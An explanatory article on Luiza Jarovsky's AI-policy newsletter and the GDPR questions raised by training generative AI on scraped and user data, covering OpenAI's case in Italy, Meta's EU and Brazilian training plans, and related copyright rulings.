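# Luiza Jarovsky's newsletter on privacy, data protection and generative AI companies

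## The newsletter, its author and the data protection rules it applies

Luiza Jarovsky, a lawyer who trained in data protection law, writes *Luiza's Newsletter*, an email publication on the legal and ethical problems of artificial intelligence. The newsletter first covered privacy, which is still the basis for many of her objections to companies that build generative AI (systems that produce text and images on request). Jarovsky has asked what OpenAI, Meta, Google and others may take from the web or from their own users as training data (the text, images and other material from which an AI model learns), what legal ground they have for taking it, and what duties they have to the people whose details it includes. In June 2026 she counted more than 92,000 subscribers, according to the newsletter's entry in Reletter, a newsletter directory.

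Jarovsky has a law degree from the University of São Paulo and a master's in law from Tel Aviv University, where she then did doctoral research in data protection law. Before the doctorate she practised law for six years, mostly for startups. A biography from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, also lists a Marie Curie fellowship in 2016 with the EU research project Privacy&Us, and the 2021 Westin Scholar Award of the International Association of Privacy Professionals. She described herself as a doctoral researcher in 2024 and signed as "PhD" by June 2026.

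### From The Privacy Whisperer to AI policy

The newsletter was previously called The Privacy Whisperer. Piwik PRO, an analytics company, used that name when it introduced Jarovsky beside a January 2023 article, and also described her as the founder of Implement Privacy, an online privacy training platform. She came to write about AI through her work on privacy. Her early article *ChatGPT and large language models are a privacy ticking bomb* appeared in a British journal for privacy lawyers when GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could still be considered the largest known language model.

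By January 2024 AI had begun to replace privacy as the newsletter's main subject. In edition 85, *When Generative AI, copyright, and privacy meet*, Jarovsky told privacy professionals that they could no longer ignore lawsuits over AI and copyright. She also predicted demand for thousands of specialists in AI governance, the work of keeping an organisation's use of AI within the law and its own policies. A few months later the newsletter's tagline, as reproduced in a list of recommendations by Techlore Dispatch, included "tech policy & regulation", and by June this had become "AI policy & regulation". The newsletter's 2026 description of itself, in Newsletterly's *Luiza's Newsletter*, lists nineteen AI-related challenges in alphabetical order, including privacy invasion.

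The newsletter's readership grew as its subject widened. An older Reletter entry lists 20,550 email subscribers at edition 96, in the first months of 2024. Jarovsky reported 26,500 subscribers in June 2024 (edition 108, *Meta's AI practices*), 42,400 that December (edition 155, *Principle-Based AI Governance*) and 59,200 in April 2025. In January 2024 she had also thanked 80,000 "followers on various platforms", but that figure is not comparable with the others because it does not count only newsletter subscribers.

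*Musings from a lawyer turned AI safety researcher*, published on the forum LessWrong, describes the newsletter's readers as mostly lawyers working on data and technology, and ranks Jarovsky among the most influential people in corporate AI governance. If that is right, her interpretation of a privacy policy reaches many of the people who advise companies on such policies.

### What an edition contains, and who pays for it

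Edition 108 is typical of the free format. Its lead item, on Meta's use of posts and photos to train AI, consists mostly of long quotations. Three are from Meta's privacy policy, and the rest are from statements by the Irish regulator, Meta and noyb, an Austrian non-profit led by Max Schrems that brings complaints under EU data protection law. In brief commentary between the quotations, Jarovsky summarises the policy in three points, directs readers to an opt-out form and warns that it is "unclear how effective" such forms are. The rest of the edition contains extracts from two academic papers, an OECD report, a Hong Kong framework for data protection in AI and a noyb complaint against Google, followed by ten job openings in AI governance.

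The method lets readers check her against the primary text on the page, but it also makes it harder to tell which arguments are hers. In the Meta item, the sharpest criticisms, including the charge that Meta's objection procedure is "a farce", come from noyb. Jarovsky repeats them with evident approval ("noyb's actions worked") and does not test them. Her own legal reasoning is easier to find elsewhere.

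Much of it is in the analyses for paying readers, and edition 155, on a Brazilian AI bill, gives a long preview of them. In it, Jarovsky goes through the bill's values and principles, compares them with EU law and draws lessons for people who write company policies. She also describes "AI exceptionalism", the claim that AI is so different that existing law does not apply to it, which she had been arguing against in the newsletter. She sees it above all in data protection and copyright. Her criticisms of AI developers mostly assume that existing law does apply to them.

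Another directory entry, Sidestack's *Luiza's Newsletter*, lists a subscription at $12 a month or $115 a year. In late 2024, paying readers received a second weekly edition besides the free one. The balance has since shifted toward paid editions, and Reletter lists the four latest in June 2026, numbers 283 to 286, as paid.

Besides selling subscriptions, Jarovsky uses the newsletter to promote live courses for professionals, sold by the AI, Tech & Privacy Academy, which she co-founded. Edition 108 opened with a discount code for two four-week courses, and its item on Meta ended with a link to one of them. The academy counted more than 750 participants at that point and more than 1,400 two years later.

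The newsletter's sponsors come from the privacy-compliance industry. Usercentrics paid for a message in edition 108 that recommended collecting marketing data "with consent". A few paragraphs later, the edition covered noyb's demand that Meta ask its users for consent. MineOS sponsored edition 85, which linked to the company's review of the record fines of 2023. The same edition presented Gal Ringel of MineOS as one of "three leading privacy experts" on a panel Jarovsky had hosted the day before. MineOS also sponsored an episode of *Luiza's Podcast* on dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as giving up data.

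Jarovsky names her sponsors, and nothing in these editions suggests that they chose her targets. But compliance software and training sell better when companies fear the law, so readers have some reason to discount her urgent tone. She also has an incentive to soften it, since the academy's former students include staff of Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Musings from a lawyer turned AI safety researcher*.

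### The rules behind the criticisms

Most of the newsletter's privacy arguments rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, even if that information is public. A name on a public blog is personal data, and so is a photo of someone posted by a friend, even if the person pictured has no account on the site. Web scraping, the automated copying of large amounts of material from public web pages, therefore raises a privacy question.

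Under Article 6 of the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six legal bases to use personal data: consent, performance of a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, stressed in an opinion on AI models that no basis ranks above another and that the organisation itself must identify the right one (EDPB, 2024). A company therefore does not breach the GDPR merely by training AI on personal data without asking for consent.

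Legitimate interest is the most important basis for AI training because it lets a company use personal data without consent. The company has to pass a three-step test, and EU Law Analysis (2024), a legal blog, emphasises that the steps are cumulative, so failing any one of them defeats the claim.

1. The company, or a third party, must pursue a legitimate interest. As the Law Society of Ireland's *Two can keep a secret* explains, the interest has to be lawful, clear and precise, and real at present; speculation about future uses will not do.
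2. The use must be necessary for that interest. If less data, or fewer kinds of data, would achieve the same result, the company fails here.
3. The interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. Lawyers call this the balancing test.

The first step is rarely the hard one for a developer that wants to train a chatbot on scraped pages. According to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*, the Board gave a conversational agent that assists users as an example of a service that can rely on legitimate interest. The second step is to decide whether the developer needed all the names and addresses on those pages to teach a model to write. The third is to decide, among other things, whether people who posted something years ago could have expected this use of it. Both decisions depend on facts that the developer knows and outsiders mostly do not,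 such as how it filtered the data, which partly explains why critics and companies can argue for years over the same three sentences of law.

Jarovsky took up the question in January 2024, before the Board had issued its opinion. She wrote that a right to scrape on this basis was "not obvious" and called it a new construction that deserved further analysis. This wording is more careful than some of her article titles.

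The law may change. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member governments agreed their position on a package of amendments, which they announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen reports in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that their text would amend the GDPR to say that developers may use personal data to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the text would leave the definition of personal data unchanged. The European Parliament will probably not settle its position before February 2027, so the existing rules apply for now.

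When a company relies on legitimate interest to use personal data, Article 21 gives people the right to object. If someone objects, the company must stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override that person's interests. Companies usually turn this right into an opt-out, meaning they use the data unless the person objects. How useful the right is then depends on how easy the form is to find and fill in.

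The GDPR also requires companies to inform people about the use of their data, because people cannot object to a use they do not know about. Article 13 covers data that a company collects from people directly, and Article 14 covers data that it obtains elsewhere, as a scraper does. Both require the company to disclose who it is, why it wants the data, which legal basis it claims and which rights people have. Article 14 makes an exception where informing people would take disproportionate effort, and a company that has copied a large part of the web has an obvious reason to invoke it.

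Data protection authorities, the public regulators in each country, enforce the rules. A company active in several EU countries deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main European establishment. This lead regulator must cooperate with the others. Meta's lead regulator is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. When noyb complained to eleven authorities about Meta's AI plans in 2024, the Irish authority was the one that negotiated with the company.

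### Consent, and Jarovsky's work on dark patterns

Consent is the legal basis Jarovsky knows best as a scholar. In 2018 she published a classification of its shortcomings in the *European Data Protection Law Review*. Under the GDPR, consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and given by a statement or a clear act. It is therefore opt-in, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. People must also be able to withdraw consent without being penalised.

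Her longer study, *Dark Patterns in Personal Data Collection* (2022), deals with interfaces that satisfy these conditions on paper and defeat them in practice. Harry Brignull, a designer, had coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for website tricks of all kinds. Jarovsky narrowed it to privacy. Her definition covers any choice in the design of an interface that serves to "manipulate the data subject's decision-making process", harming the person's privacy and benefiting the service provider. ("Data subject" is the GDPR's term for the person whom the data concern.)

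Jarovsky defines a dark pattern as a design that is both manipulative and malicious, so a design that nudges people towards sharing less data does not qualify. She counts a manipulative design as malicious if it leaves the person worse off, even if its designer meant no harm. This lets people outside a company apply the definition without knowing the designers' intent, but it also makes the definition broad. She concedes that calling something a dark pattern involves a moral judgement.

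The paper lists eleven cognitive biases that such designs exploit, including the tendency to keep default settings. It then sorts the designs into four categories that Jarovsky derived from European contract law, under which a party can get out of a contract if something distorted their decision to sign it.

| Category | Defect in contract law | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Threat | A photo app that will not run without access to location and contacts |
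| Hinder | Excessive benefit or unfair advantage | A cookie banner with "accept all" and no "reject all" |
| Mislead | Mistake | A padlock symbol beside an option that exposes data |
| Misrepresent | Fraud | A false claim that a service needs certain data in order to work |

Jarovsky has used the scheme in the newsletter. In January 2024 Facebook began prompting users to allow "link history", a record of the links they click. Jarovsky classed the prompt as a dark pattern because it pressed people to accept and had no button for refusing. She acknowledged that the feature might have improved transparency if Meta had explained it that way. She also pointed out that Meta had changed the design after she criticised an earlier version on social media, though this does not prove that her post caused the change.

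The legal half of the paper is weaker. Jarovsky argues that the GDPR concentrates on the processing of data and leaves the moment before it, when an interface extracts the data, "practically unregulated". Yet the GDPR's definition of processing includes collection, and Article 25, which she quotes, already applies when a company decides how it will process data. The gap was narrower than she suggested, and regulators have since worked to fill it. In Principle's *"Dark patterns" targeted by EU institutions* reports that the European Data Protection Board drew up its own categories of deceptive design, including "obstructing" and "left in the dark", and considers that such designs may breach the GDPR's principles. Trzaskowski's *Manipulation by design*, which cites Jarovsky's paper among the legal research, notes that the term "dark patterns" has also entered legislation, including California's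 privacy act and the EU's Digital Services Act.

AI training poses a bigger difficulty, which the paper itself points to. Jarovsky writes that consent is the only one of the six legal bases that dark patterns could affect, because the others do not depend on a decision by the person. A company that relies on legitimate interest never asks for such a decision, so her strongest argument, that manipulated consent is invalid, does not apply. She can still use the "hinder" category, which fits an opt-out form that wears people down, and the GDPR's requirement of fairness. She puts great hope in fairness, but acknowledges that the law does not define it and that whether it outlaws dark patterns is unsettled. OpenAI chose legitimate interest for its training data, so her case against scraping had to rely on the three-step test instead.

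## Training data taken from the web, and the overlap of privacy and copyright, 2023–2024

In edition 85, from January 2024, Jarovsky discussed her doubts about legitimate interest alongside the growing number of copyright lawsuits against AI companies. She wrote that developers train large language models by scraping the web so widely that they "digest" all of it. In earlier editions, she had covered whether this scraping is lawful and what rights it leaves to the people in the data. Edition 85 added a reason for privacy professionals to follow the copyright cases too.

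Jarovsky's main evidence on privacy was a statement that she described as "slightly hidden" in OpenAI's help centre. In it, OpenAI gave four reasons for relying on legitimate interest: its language models bring significant benefits, those benefits require a large amount of information, it does not mean to affect individuals negatively, and its main sources are already public.

Under the three-step test, the benefits supply a legitimate interest. The need for a large amount of information only partly establishes necessity, since it does not show that the names are needed. The last two reasons belong to the balancing test. Jarovsky did not analyze the statement this way in edition 85, but referred readers to the previous week's edition for her analysis.

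Jarovsky predicts that if courts ban or restrict scraping on copyright grounds, AI companies will have to find training data elsewhere. The new sources may also contain personal data, and using them may raise new data protection problems. The American dispute over "fair use", the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission, therefore matters to privacy lawyers, as does the question of whether generative AI gives copied works a new, "transformative" purpose.

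This is a modest claim about what companies will do next. Jarovsky did not argue that unlawfully copying a text also breaches privacy law, although regulators have since come close to that position.

### One blog post, two questions

Suppose Marta Lind writes on her public blog, under her own name, about her first year running a bakery in a small town. A developer's scraper copies the page.

Copyright law determines whether the developer may copy the text. In the United States, the developer would argue fair use. In the European Union, it would cite a 2019 directive that permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has objected. Data protection law also applies because Lind's name, town and financial situation are personal data, so the developer needs a legal basis to store them and train on them.

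If Lind has published the post under a licence that lets anyone copy it, the copyright problem goes away, but the developer still needs a legal basis. European regulators state in the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, that people do not consent to scraping by putting their details online. The lack of a robots.txt file, which site owners use to tell automated programs which pages to avoid, does not count as consent either.

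If the developer instead thoroughly removes the name, the town and everything else that could identify Lind, the GDPR no longer applies to what remains, but the developer has still copied her sentences and must justify that under copyright law. The privacy and copyright claims can also belong to different people. If the post complains about Lind's landlord, a licence from Lind covers the text but doesn't address the privacy claim of the landlord, who owns no copyright in the post and may not know it exists.

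The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has written that scraping is not lawful under data protection law if it infringes other legislation, such as intellectual property or contract law. A developer that breaks those laws fails whatever legal basis it chooses. The European regulators likewise require the purpose of the scraping to be lawful. Losing on copyright may therefore mean losing on data protection as well, though a developer that wins must still pass the three-step test. This gives privacy lawyers a more direct reason to read copyright rulings than the one Jarovsky gave them.

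### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy came closest to testing the privacy criticism. The case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante was also concerned about unlawful processing of people's data and the lack of any system to keep children out, according to WilmerHale's *Italy’s Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI switched ChatGPT off for Italian users. It had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever was higher, Fortune (2023) reported. A spokesperson said the company looked forward to working with the regulator and "educating them on how our systems are built and used".

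Privacy World (2023), a legal blog, described the ban as perhaps the most draconian tool the Garante had. It also raised a bigger problem, that the viability of AI might come into question if developers could not lawfully acquire training data.

The Garante let ChatGPT return on much milder terms than that. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, lists nine conditions. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining the training to everyone affected, including people who had never used ChatGPT, and give them ways to correct or erase their data. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, though the Garante left open the use of legitimate interest instead. It also had to add an age check and run an information campaign in the Italian media. None of the conditions required OpenAI to delete its training data or retrain a model. ChatGPT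 was back by the end of April 2023.

During the investigation, OpenAI told the Garante that 99% of its pre-training data, the bulk text from which a model first learns, came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of copied web pages. It said it licensed the remaining 1% from third parties, excluded sites with large volumes of personal data, avoided the dark web and used software to remove personal information.

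The Garante published its final decision on 20 December 2024, fining OpenAI €15 million and ordering it to run a six-month publicity campaign. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the regulator announced that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis". The decision itself made a narrower finding, that OpenAI could not prove it had settled on any legal basis by 30 November 2022, the day it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI produced a written assessment of its legitimate interest but could not show that it had completed it by that date. The Garante also found that, as of March 2023, the privacy policy existed only in English and did not mention that users' or non-users' data might be used to train a model. It made separate findings on the unreported leak, the missing age checks and the 2023 information campaign, which OpenAI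 had run without the Garante's agreement.

Jarovsky had questioned whether legitimate interest can justify training on scraped data. The Garante did not decide this and sent the question to Ireland, where OpenAI by then had its European establishment. It also sent Ireland a complaint about the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the civil court in Rome, annulled the whole decision. The court ruled only on which regulator had the power to decide the case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, nine months before the Garante adopted the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by 15 February. The judge held that a pending case must move to the lead regulator if the company acquires an EU establishment before the final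 decision, whether or not the breach has ended. She accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, so she did not examine the others, which included the legal basis for training.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the allegations now. ADVANT Nctm (2026), in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order*, expects the Irish regulator to take them up. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape*, doubt that it can. A lead regulator's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no establishment anywhere in the EU when it launched ChatGPT. If they are right, no regulator can now punish OpenAI for what it did before it had one, and another foreign developer could escape a pending fine by opening an EU office in time. They think the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the point.

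The Italian case therefore gives Jarovsky less support than the headlines of December 2024 suggested. A regulator that had seen OpenAI's documents concluded that the company did its training before justifying it, and no court has found that conclusion wrong. But the fine no longer stands, and nobody in the case ruled that scraping for training is unlawful in itself.

### Whether anyone could ask for consent

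Developers have a practical reason for not seeking consent. A company that scrapes a billion pages has no relationship with the people named on them and often no way to contact them. To ask them, it would first have to identify them, which would mean collecting more personal data. Solove and Hartzog respond in *The Great Scrape* that the scraping itself is the problem, describing it as mass, unauthorised extraction for unspecified purposes, carried out as if public data were "free for the taking".

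Europe's regulators have largely accepted the developers' point about consent, but they do not think it settles the matter. In May 2024 their joint taskforce on ChatGPT noted OpenAI's reliance on legitimate interest and stressed that it required a careful balancing of interests, according to Ashurst, a law firm. The fuller opinion followed in December.

Jarovsky (2024) responded the next day in *AI Companies*, without the caution she had shown in January. "Most AI companies developing AI models today fail to pass the balancing test", she wrote, and so had no lawful ground for training on personal data in the EU. The free part of the edition does not support this by examining any company's filters or assessments, and the analysis that follows is only for paying subscribers. Her point about anonymity was better supported. The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, but the Board accepts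 that a model is anonymous only where the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. Jarovsky guessed that very few companies, if any, would manage to show that.

She also wrote that the authorities could enforce the law, explain what compliance requires, or say why the GDPR applies differently to AI. The EDPB had chosen to explain, which she called the strictest option for companies, one that left no room for "it's not feasible" excuses. It is hard to see why an explanation should be stricter than enforcement. In its draft guidelines of July 2026, the EDPB also accepts infeasibility as an answer on two important points. It says that consent would "most probably not be an applicable legal basis" for scraping, because developers cannot identify and ask everyone. It also allows the disproportionate-effort exception to the duty to inform people, for instance when a developer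 gathers twenty years of forum posts that carry no direct identifiers, though the developer must then publish the information instead. But a developer that has scraped a closed group of 5,000 people along with their email addresses must write to them.

Elsewhere, the draft says developers should limit what they collect before they start and consider whether synthetic data would be enough. They should also skip sites that clearly refuse scrapers. The Board wants developers to think carefully before training because they cannot easily remove a person's data from a trained model.

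| What the developer scrapes | The Board's view |
|---|---|
| A freely accessible platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its users it may happen | Users can reasonably expect it |
| A platform that blocks scrapers and rules out the use of its users' data for AI | Users cannot reasonably expect it |
| Public voice recordings for a voice generator, with no added safeguards | Legitimate interest is not available |
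| Text that people clearly made public themselves, leaving out works whose owners object to mining, with safeguards against memorisation and a public list of sources | The balancing test is generally met |

Marta Lind's post fits the last row fairly well if she has not objected to mining and the developer has the safeguards in place. Her landlord does not fit, because he made nothing public. Scraping software cannot easily separate the two cases, and any large crawl of the web will include many people like him. The Board has rejected the view that training on scraped data is always unlawful, but the case it describes as safe is much simpler than what a crawl collects. In the last row, respect for copyright is also part of the case for legitimate interest, which connects the two subjects of edition 85.

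### Copyright in the courts

In the best-known suit of that winter, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over its use of the newspaper's articles. OpenAI first responded publicly in January 2024, as Willison noted at the time in *OpenAI and journalism*. The case later affected privacy, though not in the way Jarovsky had predicted. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete, because they might contain evidence of copying. OpenAI's general duty to keep new conversations ended that autumn.

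In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a music rights society that had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held that lyrics a model has memorised and can reproduce count as copies, and that the exception for text and data mining does not cover them. This was a first-instance judgment, open to appeal. Memorisation also matters to the privacy argument, because the Board considers whether someone can extract the training data when it decides whether a model is anonymous. Evidence that a model can reproduce song lyrics does not prove that it can also reproduce home addresses, but it makes a general claim of anonymity harder to defend.

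*Bartz v. Anthropic*, an American case about books, bears most directly on Jarovsky's prediction that companies would look for other sources. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on the authors' books was fair use. Anthropic had also bought print books in bulk and scanned them, which he considered lawful. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the millions of pirated copies the company had downloaded to build a permanent library. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over those copies, and the judge gave the settlement preliminary approval that September.

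Anthropic thus did what Jarovsky expected and moved to another source when the first carried a legal risk. It is less clear that this harmed privacy. Published books probably contain fewer details about private people than the same amount of text from forums and personal blogs, so a copyright rule that pushes developers towards books could reduce the personal data in their models. Her worry applies better to companies that replace scraped pages with what their own users write and upload.

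## Meta's use of posts and photos, and the argument over consent, from 2024

Meta has roughly 400 million users in Europe, and their posts are an obvious alternative to scraped web pages as training data. In edition 108, from June 2024, Jarovsky wrote that, according to Meta's generative AI policy, the company trains its models on users' posts and pictures, the training data include personal information, and people without an account are also affected.

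All three follow from the passages she quoted, though the second is worded a little more strongly than its source. That passage covered material Meta collects from the web or licenses from other companies, such as a blog post with its author's name. Meta added that it does not specifically link such details to any Meta account. Jarovsky quoted this reassurance but left it out of her summary.

The point about people without accounts is the hardest for Meta to answer. Suppose Tomas Berg has never used Facebook. A friend posts a public photo of him at a wedding, with the caption "Tomas, two weeks out of hospital". Under the policy, Meta can train on both the photo and the caption. Tomas never accepted Meta's terms, gets no notice when they change and may not know that the photo exists. The caption also reveals information about his health, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects more strictly than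 ordinary personal data.

### noyb's case for consent

On 6 June 2024, noyb filed eleven complaints against Meta. In the Irish version, it argued that Meta failed every step of the legitimate interest test and needed opt-in consent (noyb, 2024). Meta had described its interest as developing and improving "artificial intelligence technology". noyb replied that this was a means rather than a purpose, just as an airplane is a way to get to Paris and not a reason to go. Meta's wording would also cover photo filters, credit ranking and military drones.

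noyb also relied on *Bundeskartellamt*, a 2023 judgment in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. In it, the EU's Court of Justice refused to let Meta justify personalised advertising by legitimate interest. If Meta needs consent to show people advertisements, noyb argued, it can hardly do without consent when it puts the same data into a model from which it cannot remove them.

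noyb called the judgment "crystal clear", but it is less clear about training. The court accepted that advertising can be a legitimate interest. Meta lost on the balancing test, because users could not reasonably expect the company to use their data this way without asking. Personalised advertising also singles out each user in order to show that user something different. Training on posts stripped of identifying details does not, so a court would have to weigh the interests again.

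Meta argued that it would use only public content from adults, and that its models needed this content to reflect European languages, cultures and history. When the Irish regulator asked for a delay, Meta called the request "a step backwards for European innovation". noyb answered that the GDPR allows almost anything with valid consent, so Meta could go ahead once it asked users for consent. Jarovsky quoted both statements but did not consider whether Meta needed the data.

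noyb took up that question in May 2025, when it sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop. noyb argued that Meta could learn Europe's languages from the posts of the 10% or more of users who might agree. It added that OpenAI and Mistral had built better models without any access to social media data. The 10% figure is a guess, and the people who agree may not be typical. The comparison with competitors is more awkward for Meta, because the company has to show that it needs the data.

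*Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, a commentary from the same month, makes a good case for the opt-out. People can withdraw consent, so relying on it would still leave the problem of removing their data from a trained model. It also argues that the activists are inconsistent, because they seem to accept legitimate interest when a developer cannot easily reach people, yet demand consent from Meta, which can notify its users and offer them a form.

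This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because Meta can ask its users for consent through its app or by email. A scraper's best excuse for not asking is that it can't, and the EDPB largely accepts that excuse in its draft guidelines.

An opt-in rule would do little for Tomas, however. Meta would ask his friend, who cannot consent on his behalf. Meta would then have to leave out every post that shows or mentions someone else, or still rely on legitimate interest for those people. noyb's remedy works best for what users post about themselves.

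### The objection form

Jarovsky did not describe testing the opt-out forms she doubted. noyb did test Meta's, and its complaint describes the route a Facebook or Instagram user had to take in 2024:

1. Meta sent an email whose subject line mentioned neither AI nor the right to object.
2. Users who clicked the link to the form had to log in, although the link already contained a code that identified them.
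3. After logging in they landed on their news feed, so they had to return to the email and click again.
4. The form required their country and email address, both of which Meta knew, and a reason for objecting.
5. Meta approved the objection, in one test within 50 seconds, when the reason entered was "no reasons given".

If Meta accepted objections without a reason, the main effect of demanding one was to discourage people from objecting. The design fits the "hinder" category in Jarovsky's classification of dark patterns, though she didn't make that connection in the edition.

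Tomas could not have used this form, because it required an account. A separate form for information from outside sources required a screenshot of an AI system producing the person's details, so he would have had to find his own details in a model's output before he could complain.

Meta later made its objection form easier to use, put it in the apps and gave users longer notice, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). DIGIT reported that Meta also promised to honour objections it had already received. By May 2025 Meta accepted objections from people without accounts and did not make approval depend on the reasons given. According to the commentary on Meta's plan, this is more than Article 21 requires.

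The form was still in use in October 2026. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) described users who objected through Instagram and received approval by email. Cole, whose own accounts are American, got only an error page when she tried through connections in London and Belgium.

Submitting an objection is therefore easier than when Jarovsky wrote, but this does not show that Meta excludes the person's data from training. noyb doubted that it could, because posts and photos on a social network often concern several people and Meta may not link all of them to an account. An objection also applies only to future training. What happens to the data after Meta approves an objection is still "unclear", as Jarovsky put it, because nobody outside Meta has published a check.

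### The pause, the restart and the Cologne ruling

Meta paused its European plans in June 2024. Jarovsky credited noyb, whose complaints probably added pressure to a regulatory process that was already under way. The timing supports her, because Meta had said publicly that it had dealt with the Irish regulator's enquiries and was due to start using the data on 26 June. The regulator welcomed the pause on 14 June, eight days after the complaints. But Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model* reports that the Irish regulator had been examining the plan since March and had raised concerns, and that the Hamburg regulator supported its action.

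The Irish regulator then asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, and the EDPB published it in December 2024. Meta revised its plan and announced in April 2025 that on 27 May it would start training on adults' public posts and comments and on what people typed to its AI assistant. It would exclude private messages unless someone in the chat shared them with Meta's AI.

noyb's letter threatened an EU-wide injunction and a claim for damages. At €500 for each of 400 million users, it calculated, Meta could owe about €200 billion. That sum assumes that every user joins and wins, so it is better read as a bargaining position than a forecast.

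The German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW was the first to go to court. It sent Meta a warning on 30 April and applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction on 12 May, heise online's *Urgent decision* reports. The court heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day.

The judges held that Meta passed all three steps of the legitimate interest test. As Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025) explains, they accepted that Meta needed broad European data to build models suited to the region. They also found that an average user could object easily and that six weeks was long enough to decide. On this point they rejected the criticism that Jarovsky had repeated from noyb, though they were judging the improved 2025 form, not the one noyb had tested.

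The court had more difficulty with sensitive data. The ban in Article 9 has an exception for details that people have made public themselves, which covers users who post about their own health or politics. For people like Tomas, who have not published such details, the judges relied on an older ruling on Google's search engine. They reasoned that the ban does not apply because training does not target particular individuals, and that the person has to ask for removal.

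The comparison with search is weak here because anyone can search for their own name and find the page they want Google to stop listing, but Tomas can't look through Meta's training data. The ruling leaves him with a right to object to the use of a photo he may never have seen.

Freshfields, a law firm, welcomed the decision as convincing and good for innovation. Pesch (2025), a professor of data protection law, is much more critical in *AI hot mess*. She objects that the judges relied on informal statements from a Meta product director, which did not meet the requirements for statements in place of an oath. They also gave weight to the Irish regulator's short press release from the night before the hearing, which cited no provision of the GDPR. She reports, based on accounts from two people who attended, one of them from the plaintiff's side, that the judges reversed the views they had expressed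 at the hearing.

Hamburg's regulator told the court at the hearing that he had serious concerns and would start an urgency procedure to stop Meta in Germany. He dropped the plan on 27 May, the day Meta began training, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position.

The ruling has limited force as a precedent. Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA* notes that the ruling rests on a summary assessment and that full proceedings could end differently, although nobody can appeal the refusal of the injunction. The court also had no time to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In noyb's *Meta AI* (2025), Schrems stressed that an applicant must prove more for an interim injunction than in an ordinary case. noyb said it was planning its own EU-wide action, but it is unclear whether it filed one.

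A Dutch foundation, SOMI, tried again in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein a month after the training began. A court there dismissed its application in August 2025 because the matter was not urgent enough, so it did not decide whether the training was lawful.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that the commission "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of personal data for training. This makes the Cologne court's reliance on the commission's press release look less sound. The commission had expected a report from Meta on its safeguards in October 2025, but according to the annual report, this is due only after Meta completes a training run with European data.

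The Data Protection Commission used the same wording about LinkedIn, which began a similar programme in November 2025, but added that it saw no need for further intervention there at present, an assurance it did not give Meta. On 4 December 2026 it disclosed new talks with several technology companies in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), which also covers model training.

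In October 2026 Meta also changed its terms for business accounts to let it use content from websites connected to those accounts, including for training. Cole reports that after protests Meta delayed the change to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the permission to advertising and business products. The new wording still lets Meta use the content to develop those products.

### Brazil and the rest of the world

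Jarovsky ended her discussion of the European pause by writing that "for the rest of the world, nothing changes". She added that everything people posted on Meta's products was "fair game" for training. Her first statement correctly described the effect of the Irish regulator's action, but it did not remain true.

On 2 July 2024, about two weeks after the edition, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' personal data. The country had 102 million active Facebook users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*. Brazilian law also recognises legitimate interest as a legal basis, but the authority considered it inadequate here because posts and photos can reveal people's religion, politics or sexuality. It added that people who had posted for family and friends, sometimes years earlier, could not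 have expected this use.

The authority also compared how Meta treated Brazilians and Europeans. Meta had told EU users about the change by email and in the apps, while Brazilians could learn of it only from the online privacy policy. They then needed eight steps to reach the objection form. The Brazilian procedure was worse than the European one, which noyb had complained about.

Meta asked the authority to reconsider. On 10 July the authority refused to lift the order because Meta had set no dates for its proposed safeguards, but it gave the company five more working days to produce a plan. On 30 August it accepted the plan and let Meta resume, except with data from people under 18. Meta had promised 30 days' notice by email and in the apps, a form with fewer clicks that people without accounts could also use, and pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes.

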